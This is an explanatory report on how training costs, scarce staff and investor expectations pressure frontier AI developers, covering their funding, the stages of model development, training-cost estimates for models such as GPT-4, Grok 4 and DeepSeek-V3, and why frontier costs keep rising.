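# Training Costs, Scarce Talent and Investor Expectations as Pressures on Frontier AI Developers

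## Frontier developers, their costs and their funders

Frontier developers are the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, over weeks or months of calculation on text, code and images, until it can answer questions, write software or do office work. The few companies that can build one all face rising development costs, a shortage of people who know how to do the work, and funders who expect steady progress. How much pressure these conditions put on a particular company depends a good deal on who funds it.

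### The companies and their backers

Google and Meta build their models inside much larger businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $82 billion of its $127.6 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026 from advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and that income helps pay for its Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, came late to the frontier. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) described the newly launched Muse and Muse Wonder as "our first frontier model". A unit of such a parent has to persuade the company to fund its next model, but it doesn't have to find an investor before starting.

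Even so, the parent companies' operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover what they are building. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, for its cloud customers as well as for Gemini. It sold debt and new shares during the same months, though it was not short of money, with $265.1 billion in cash and securities. Meta's spending exceeded its operating cash by $2.1 billion.

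OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, have no parent company to fund them. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies partly on CNBC. With losses like these, OpenAI has to keep raising money from outside. It is still private, and in early November it collected about $11 billion, the first part of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic instead listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens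 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI are stand-alone companies, but both have backing from larger technology companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic after the listing at about 14.7% and Alphabet's at about 13.7%. Alphabet, the parent of one frontier developer, is therefore a part-owner of another. Amazon also committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February.

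xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is a third type. It merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, in a deal that Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026) valued at $1.25 trillion. The merged group's AI business is an odd one. Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reported $7.6 billion of AI revenue for the third quarter, mostly from renting out data-centre capacity, with Anthropic and Google among the tenants. AI also took $16.4 billion of the group's $19.6 billion in capital spending. Musk's rivals, in other words, help to pay for his chips.

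The AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to Epoch AI's overview *The finances of AI*. Chinese developers still attract outside investment. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, was close to completing a round of about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in October, with the battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent among its biggest investors, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI in Paris, is also private and is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

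### From an idea to a released model

Compute is the processing capacity, in chips and time, that a developer uses to train or run models. Ten thousand chips working for thirty days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. Twenty thousand chips supply the same amount in fifteen days, though in practice some of it is wasted while chips wait for one another. Nearly every step towards releasing a model uses compute, but the steps differ in how much compute, staff and calendar time they need.

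1. Experiments. Researchers try out ideas about data, model design and training methods in small runs, where a mistake is cheap, and project from a series of these how a large run would turn out. Many of the ideas fail. The work uses a lot of chips in total, and it depends heavily on scarce people, since somebody has to guess which ideas deserve the chips.

2. The final training run. This is the single run that produces the released model, without the experiments that led to it. The model works through an enormous body of material made up of tokens (small units of text, code or images) and predicts each next token in turn, and after each batch of predictions the computers adjust its numbers slightly to reduce the error. The run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. It needs comparatively few staff, who watch for hardware faults and for signs that the training has become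 unstable, and hiring more of them would not make it much shorter.

3. Further training. A model that only predicts text is not yet a usable assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It also sets the model tasks with checkable results, such as repairing a faulty program, and reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts. Some safety work happens here, for instance when the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The step takes chips and a good deal of staff time, because people have to design the tasks and the checks.

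4. Testing. Staff, and sometimes outside examiners, measure what the model can do and look for ways in which it could cause harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network. If they find a serious problem, the model may go back for more training. Testing usually needs far fewer chips than the final run. Its main costs are skilled people and days on the calendar, during which a finished model earns nothing.

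5. Release. The developer decides who gets the model, when, and with which safeguards. A release can be partial: Alphabet announced a model called Gemini 4 Carbon in October and, as IBTimes UK reported, planned to offer it initially only to selected cyber defenders.

6. Inference. This is the running of a trained model to answer users. It takes chips for as long as anyone uses the model, and the bill grows with the number and length of the answers. It is also the step that brings in money.

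In practice, the steps overlap, because developers run experiments for the next model while still testing the last one. The steps also compete for chips. If a developer has a fixed stock, using more chips to serve paying customers leaves fewer for research, including safety research. "Research compute" means all the compute a developer uses for experiments, failed runs, unreleased models and final runs. It can be much larger than the compute used for any one final run.

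### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to raise money is to sell shares, which give investors part of the company and which the company never has to pay back. Convertible notes are loans that the lender can swap for shares later. Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in such notes at the end of June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A developer must repay ordinary debt on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much revenue its models bring in. Another company can also borrow instead of the developer. In one arrangement, a company set up solely for this purpose borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic. A parent company funds its AI unit from its profits through the annual budget. Customers pay by the token or through a monthly subscription.

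Of all the funders, cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, have the most complicated relationships with developers. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which pays both of them for computing. Both also resell Claude to their customers and offer models that compete with it. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Critics call the arrangements circular because the cloud companies get back some of the money they invest as payment for computing.

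Companies often announce what customers pay them as run-rate revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. They may never earn that much in an actual year. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) quoted Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who spoke in October of a "half-trillion dollar revenue run rate"; four times the quarter's $127.6 billion is $510 billion. A run rate is only slightly misleading for a company growing by 25% a year, but it is more misleading for Anthropic. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives a run rate of $67.8 billion, but it had booked only $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. If its fourth-quarter revenue only equalled the third quarter's, its revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion.

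### What makes a pressure structural

A structural pressure is one that comes from a company's position and would act on whoever ran the company. Position covers the contracts the company has signed, the cash it holds, what its rivals are doing, who owns it, and what its staff could earn elsewhere.

A manager's preference is different because it ends when the manager leaves, and a one-off crisis ends when its cause does. In February 2026, for example, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company had placed on military use of its technology. The designation was serious for Anthropic, but it affected one company for one reason, and a court or a settlement can end it.

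Legal duties are harder to separate from structural pressure, since they too bind whoever is in charge. But a law requires a particular act, while a structural pressure leaves every option open and makes some harder to choose. For example, no chief executive may sell shares to the public in the United States without a prospectus. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future compute, often whether or not the buyer uses it, impose a legal duty to pay and also create structural pressure. Such a contract need not require the developer to release a model in any particular month, but the developer has to find the money, and one way is to release a new model that customers will pay for.

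One way to sort these forces is to imagine replacing the chief executive with the most cautious person available and keeping everything else the same, including the company's contracts, bank balance, rivals and owners. One can then ask which of the company's decisions would change.

OpenAI's delayed listing is an example. Saini and Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026 and gave AI safety as the reason. They also reported that volatile markets were leading other companies to postpone their offerings, so caution about AI may not be the whole explanation. But Anthropic listed in the same season, which suggests that an executive could choose the date. A cautious successor to Altman would still inherit an operating loss of nearly $11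 billion a quarter and would have to cover it from investors, earn more from customers, or cut spending. Cutting is a real option, but most of the disagreement is about how much the company would lose in customers, staff and standing. The test therefore works best when it covers what the company would lose by making the cautious choice, as well as whether the new executive would make it.

The answer also depends on when the replacement happens. Developers order compute years before they know how much of it they can sell, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that if growth came in at five times a year instead of ten, "then you go bankrupt". A replacement who arrived before the order was signed could still choose its size, but even a very cautious one who arrived afterwards would have to live with it. Calling a pressure structural therefore doesn't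 excuse the people who took it on.

Anthropic may be the closest real test of the thought experiment. Amodei has publicly called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which Saini and Wang presented as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The release does not establish that even a worried executive has to keep pace with competitors, because the motive is the reporters' interpretation, Anthropic may have judged the model safe to release, and Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down was not a promise that Anthropic would do so alone.

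A developer can also be under real pressure and still resist it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message Amodei wrote on the day of the listing: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A company under pressure can coherently promise this, but only its later conduct can show whether it keeps the promise. If a developer loses customers by holding back a finished model, that is evidence that the pressure exists and that the company withstood it. A developer that releases a model quickly may have felt no pressure and finished its tests. To tell whether pressure affected a release, one needs to know not only the date but also what the developer would have lost by waiting and whether that changed its decision.

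The claim to test is that rising costs, scarce specialists and expectant investors lead frontier developers to release models sooner, and do less safety work, than they would otherwise choose. Safety work means the testing, safeguards, security and research that are supposed to keep models from causing serious harm. According to the claim, each of these pressures makes delay harmful to a developer, whoever runs it. Because all three act at once, a developer that slows down risks its income, staff and funding together.

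"Otherwise" refers to the same company with the same people and beliefs, but without the three pressures. A developer that would have done just as little safety work without them does not support the claim.

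## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Published figures for the cost of training a single model can differ twentyfold and all be correct, because people use "training cost" for at least four different amounts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. OpenAI has not published what it spent on the model, but *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the main amounts from public information about chips, prices and training times.

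| Meaning of "training cost" | What it counts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final run | The value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at rental prices | The same chip-hours at a cloud company's hourly price | about $80 million |
| Full development cost | Research compute and staff as well as the final run | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware | Chips, servers and networking, bought outright | $800 million |

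The amortized cost is low because a company that buys chips still owns them when the run ends. A rental price is higher because it also covers the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit. Across the models in the study, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average, and the $80 million figure comes from applying that ratio to GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices overstate what most frontier developers pay, since the developers usually own their chips or have private agreements.

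The full development cost in the table is derived from two of the study's results. The researchers estimated the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost for the four models they examined in depth, which would put GPT-4's total between $141 million and $191 million.

The amortized cost helps in judging whether a model will pay for itself, while the purchase price shows how much money someone must commit before training starts. That money need not come from the developer. In 2024, OpenAI still owned no significant amount of compute and used Microsoft's data centres, according to Epoch AI. The up-front sums have since become much larger. Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, although a centre of that size can train many models and also serve customers.

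### How the $40 million estimate works

Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip-hours of the final training run by an hourly charge for the hardware, then add the cost of electricity. Their prices and factors are enough to reproduce the GPT-4 figure, assuming that OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 chips, as the press has reported, and that the run lasted 91 days.

1. The installed price of a chip. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. The server around it, with its other processors, memory and the maker's margin, multiplies that by 1.66, to $24,900. Networking between servers takes up about 19% of the price of a whole cluster, which means adding 23% to the price of the servers. That gives about $30,600 per chip, and $800 million would buy roughly 26,000 chips at that price.

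2. The chip's value when the run began. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so older ones lose value, and the study assumes that a chip is worth 72% of its price after one year and keeps falling at that rate. Buyers could get A100s from about August 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a 91-day run would have started in May of that year, when each installed chip was worth about $17,400.

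3. The hourly charge. At that point the chip was losing value at a rate of 32% a year, or $5,600. (The loss over a full year is only 28%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value.) Dividing $5,600 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives $0.64 an hour.

4. The run. Twenty-six thousand chips working for 91 days supply 56.8 million chip-hours. At $0.64 each, they cost about $36 million.

5. Electricity. The researchers estimate it from the chips' power rating, how hard they work, the overhead for cooling and the industrial price of power. It averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy across their models, which would add $3.6 million and bring GPT-4 to $40 million.

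The published purchase price and amortized cost are therefore consistent if the training run took about three months. This only checks the arithmetic, because the number of chips and their price are also estimates.

The errors could be large. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for a model trained on chips of this kind, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours. The depreciation rate matters less, though it looks like the most arbitrary part of the method. Moving it to either end of its plausible range changes the estimated costs by 10% to 15% on average.

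Only two developers had published enough to test the method. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours on a cluster that cost $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. The rental method gave $1.5 million for this run and the amortized method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers, the reported budget implies about $1.2 million for the final run, which lies between the two estimates. Both models were small compared with GPT-4, so these tests show only that the method gives the right order of magnitude.

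### Growth and the main items of cost

Cottier and colleagues measured cost growth across 41 models published up to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. The amortized cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using rental prices gave almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, which suggests that the choice of method affects the estimated cost of a particular model much more than the trend. An earlier summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), gave a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Because the confidence levels differ, the revised estimate's gain in precision is smaller than the two intervals suggest.

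If the trend continued, the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The researchers projected this from 2023 data and thought costs might reach that level sooner.

The study puts computing hardware at 47–64% of the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, research staff at 29–49% and energy at 2–6%. The staff share includes company shares given to employees as part of their pay; without them, it falls to 19–33%. The staff estimate is the weakest of the three. It relies on the number of people named on each model's paper (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4, 941 for Gemini Ultra), a guess at how much of their time each spent on the model, and an assumed median cost of $330,000 a year per full-time person, far below what the most sought-after researchers now earn. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, partly because Google's own chips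 are cheap for Google, which reduces the hardware cost. The totals leave out the data centre's buildings, the purchase of training data and interest on loans.

More recent accounts are available for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Staff therefore made up 25% and 28% of combined spending on research compute and staff, even counting employees who do no research. These shares are lower than in the older estimates, though neither company is at the frontier and wages in China are lower.

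Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts the growth of training costs for frontier models at 3.5 times a year. Over three years, a cost growing at this rate becomes 43 times as large, whereas one growing 2.4 times a year becomes 14 times as large.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the most recent frontier model with a detailed public cost estimate. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. The median estimate was the same whether Epoch used rental prices, at about $2 an hour, or depreciation and electricity, so the twofold gap between these methods in the older data does not always hold. The estimate of chip-hours relies largely on vague public statements by xAI. The increase from GPT-4's $40 million to Grok 4's $490 million over 28 months implies growth of about 2.9 times a year, which is between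 the two published rates, but two uncertain estimates are weak evidence of a trend.

### Most research compute goes to something else

All these figures start from the final run, but the final runs of released models were only a small part of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research compute that year, including roughly $500 million on those final runs, and another $1.8 billion on inference.

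The totals come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would put actual research spending at $2 billion. The assumption hardly affects the conclusion, because the final runs would be 12.5% of the total if OpenAI had spent only the $1 billion, and about 8% if it was spreading the cost over three years.

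To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI added up the costs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the largest. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that its run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The run would have cost $130 million at the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion at the high end. Neither extreme is likely, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

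The investor documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, but audited accounts that leaked later are at least compatible with them. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If $5 billion of that went to compute, $2.8 billion would remain for researchers' pay and everything else, which is plausible. Research and development spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, TechSpot reported, with $10.59 billion of it going to Microsoft. The published figures do not separate final training runs from other research, so there is no comparable breakdown for OpenAI in 2025.

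MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute in their listing documents. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those sums with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% of spending at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a single video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending at all three companies.

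The rest of the money pays for other research compute, some of it used to generate training data. Cottier and colleagues allowed for much less of this. They assumed that total compute for GPT-4 was between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, partly because the OPT-175B team had put its total at roughly twice the largest run. OpenAI's 2024 spending implies a multiple of about ten. The two multiples are not strictly comparable, since the lower covers work towards one model and the higher covers everything the company tried in a year, including work for later models. But if each released model bears a share of the cost of this wider research, the $140–190 million figure for GPT-4 is too low.

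The pressure of rising costs therefore comes largely from research spending beyond final runs, since a frontier developer could skip one and still have most of its research bill. Denain and Wu point out that this pattern might favour followers, who can learn from the leaders which ideas work and avoid many of the failed experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax seems to, but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin.

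### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million counted

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 with a stated training cost of $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main stage of training, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million of those hours, or 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Training the model to handle longer texts then took 119,000 hours, and further training took 5,000.

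The figure is thus the cost of a final run at rental prices. DeepSeek states in its report that the costs include "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3", and not the earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the cluster. At $30,600 each, the cost of an installed A100, 2,048 chips would come to $63 million, and the H800 is a newer chip. The table of costs also does not list the separately developed R1 model from which DeepSeek transferred skills to V3 during the further training.

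The reported 2.8 million hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and estimates about 2.5 million hours. Its dollar figure is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per unit of computing. The formulas cannot be used to estimate how many hours DeepSeek used before the final run.

Many readers took $5.6 million as the price of building such a model from scratch. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models for academic readers, makes a milder version of this mistake. It compares the $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 "significantly more cost-efficient", but does not define what the GPT-4 range covers. If the range covers only the final run at rental prices, the two figures are comparable and V3's run was many times cheaper, though OpenAI had finished GPT-4 more than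 two years earlier. If it includes research or staff, the figures measure different things. Either way, the comparison does not show that DeepSeek spent less than OpenAI to get to the point where it could start the run.

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what it spent on research compute beyond the final training run. If that run made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of its research compute, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total would be $25 million to $58 million, excluding staff. Those percentages cover all of a company's models over a year, so this is only a rough estimate.

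A single dollar figure can leave out some of the work of training a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, a more open developer than DeepSeek, criticises such figures and uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example. At $2 per chip-hour, the largest model in the Olmo 3 family would cost $2.75 million, but its developers preferred to report how long the work took. In one step they tested four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to find the best one. That took nearly 37,000 chip-hours, over seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's further training. The methods and chips may differ, but the comparison suggests that DeepSeek counted only the attempt that succeeded. The Olmo 3 team also lost several days on another step because its cluster was unstable, and such delays take up staff time even if nobody bills for the chips.

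### The missing figures for 2026

Outsiders cannot yet make even these rough estimates for the models that frontier developers sell now. In July 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, a year after its release. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for any closed frontier model of 2026 (one whose developer does not release its weights), including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. If costs had grown from Grok 4's $490 million by 2.4 to 3.5 times a year, a model released in September 2026 would have cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, but that is a guess based on the trend and uses no information about GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

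Anthropic spent at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, based on figures in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The prospectus does not break that spending down by use, so the cost of training any one Claude model remains unknown.

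## Why the cost rises while computing gets cheaper

A developer can match last year's best model for a fraction of what that model cost. But the best models keep getting more capable, and this year's will probably cost about three times as much as last year's did.

The cost of staying at the frontier depends on two growth rates:

growth in cost = growth in compute used ÷ growth in compute per dollar

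Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 each year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 3.4, close to the factor of 3.5 by which training costs have grown each year. A developer that paid $100 million for a run and wants five times the compute a year later would pay $500 million at the old prices and $336 million with the newer chips.

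*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that over the past decade, compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by a factor of 2.5. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

The result is approximate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90% range) and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.36 to 1.66, so costs could grow anywhere from 2.4 to 4.4 times a year. Chips also improve unevenly. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If compute grew fivefold in a year, a training run would cost 4.7 times as much at the slower rate of chip improvement and 2.5 times as much at the faster rate.

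The relation omits better algorithms because they change how capable a model is for a given amount of compute, not what the compute costs. They save money only if the developer settles for the same capability. If algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, matching last year's $100 million model would cost about $22 million this year. Frontier developers mostly spend the saving on a larger run.

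### Why the savings go into larger runs

A model's error in predicting text falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it: error = A × compute^(−κ), where A is a constant and κ is a small positive number. If κ were 0.05, cutting the error by 10% would take 8.2 times the compute, and cutting the remaining error by another 10% would take 68 times the original amount. Each further cut of the same percentage therefore multiplies the spending needed. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that progress under such a law depends on repeated doublings of efficiency as well as larger budgets.

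Prediction error is not the same as usefulness, but scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) follow a similar pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability and modelled it as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is about 0.168 and b rises as algorithms improve. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With unchanged algorithms, a gain of that size would take 26 times the compute. Better algorithms supplied about 0.30 units, so developers had to get the other 0.25 from roughly 4.5 times the compute.

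A developer that adopted every new algorithm while holding its compute fixed would therefore keep improving, but would still fall about five and a half months further behind the frontier each year. This estimate is rough, because Ho and colleagues put the yearly gain at fixed compute between 0.1 and 0.5 units, which implies falling behind by anywhere from one to ten months a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute an even larger role. Over the period they studied, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. But they also found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. For example, Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that GPT-5 used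 about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Larger training runs improve models fairly predictably, but developers can also improve them in other ways.

Reinforcement learning, the part of further training that uses tasks with checkable results, adds to the cost. The model may attempt each task dozens of times, and every attempt uses compute just as answering a customer does. Ten thousand tasks with 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each come to 12.8 billion tokens, and attempts ten times as long would need 128 billion. This stage once used very little compute. All of DeepSeek-V3's further training took about 0.2% of its reported chip-hours.

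Experiments contribute more to the rising cost than final training runs do. If a developer spends $1 billion on research compute, including $100 million on a final run, and only the final run becomes 3.4 times as expensive, the total rises by just 24%. For the total to grow as fast as the cost of the final run, spending on experiments has to grow too. It tends to, because a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at close to full size. Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those sums include inference, so they don't show exactly how fast research spending is growing.

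### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 3 times a year to 60, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from an earlier study by Anson Ho and other colleagues in 2024. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

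Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate the rate of algorithmic progress at about 6 times a year for frontier models. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs, they first compared models within three families of Meta's Llama. Models in each family differ in size but share data and methods, so any difference in capability should come from compute. They used these differences to estimate k, the effect of compute on capability, and then measured how much frontier models had improved beyond what their extra compute would explain.

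The estimate is weak because a small change in k changes it a great deal. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 a year, another implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers distrusted the family with the high figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but lacked the data to test this.

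The highest figures are for catch-up progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the pre-training stage. For each level of capability, the researcher tracked how the least compute any model had needed to reach it fell over time. The median trend is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average weighted by the researcher's judgment is 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, so the 60 in the title is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

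Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is reachable and often know roughly how to reach it. They can also train on a stronger model's answers, which lets them benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their estimate. The frontier rate is the better guide to how much a leading developer saves on its next model, while the catch-up rate helps indicate how soon rivals can match its current model at a lower price.

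### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

The same split appears in what customers pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest market prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

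The cost of a record score can rise while computing gets cheaper because the best models generate far more tokens before they answer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Earlier work had found prices falling by a factor of up to 900 a year on some measures. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimate partly to counting the extra tokens, which a price per token leaves out.

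They also tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking at open-weight models, because anyone can download and run these, so competition leaves sellers little margin. At a fixed score, prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or about 3.2 after removing the effect of better hardware. The results are reasonably consistent for science and mathematics questions, but there were only 13 data points for programming tasks, too few to be sure that prices fell at all.

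These are costs of using models, not training them. But developers run their own models constantly in reinforcement learning and testing, so more expensive answers probably raise research costs too.

### How long a model can earn

GPT-4 led the Epoch AI index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Counting Claude 3 Opus, 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. Sometimes the lead passed between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Some of the gains were also smaller than the index's margin of error.

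A model can keep earning money after it loses the lead, but usually at lower prices. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train and at first brings in $250 million a month after running costs. Whether it earns back the training cost depends on how quickly that monthly profit falls. The table uses the rates of decline that Gundlach and colleagues found in the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

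| Fall in monthly profit | Profit in the first year | Profit over the model's life | Training cost recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 billion | No limit | After 6 months |
| Fivefold a year | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | In the 11th month |
| Tenfold a year | $1.3 billion | $1.4 billion | Never |

If the model earned only during a seven-week lead, it would bring in about $400 million.

In the middle row, the model earns $50 million a month after a year and has brought in only slightly more than it cost. The developer can rely on that shrinking income or train a successor, which would cost 3.4 times as much, or about $5 billion. To recover that cost equally quickly, the successor has to earn about $840 million a month at first. The money already spent on the old model makes no difference to this choice, since the developer can't get it back either way.

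The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because lower prices attract more use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than computing costs were falling, so total spending kept rising, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. Subscribers may also stay with a company through several models. However, the $1.5 billion excludes experiments and staff, which can cost several times as much as the final run.

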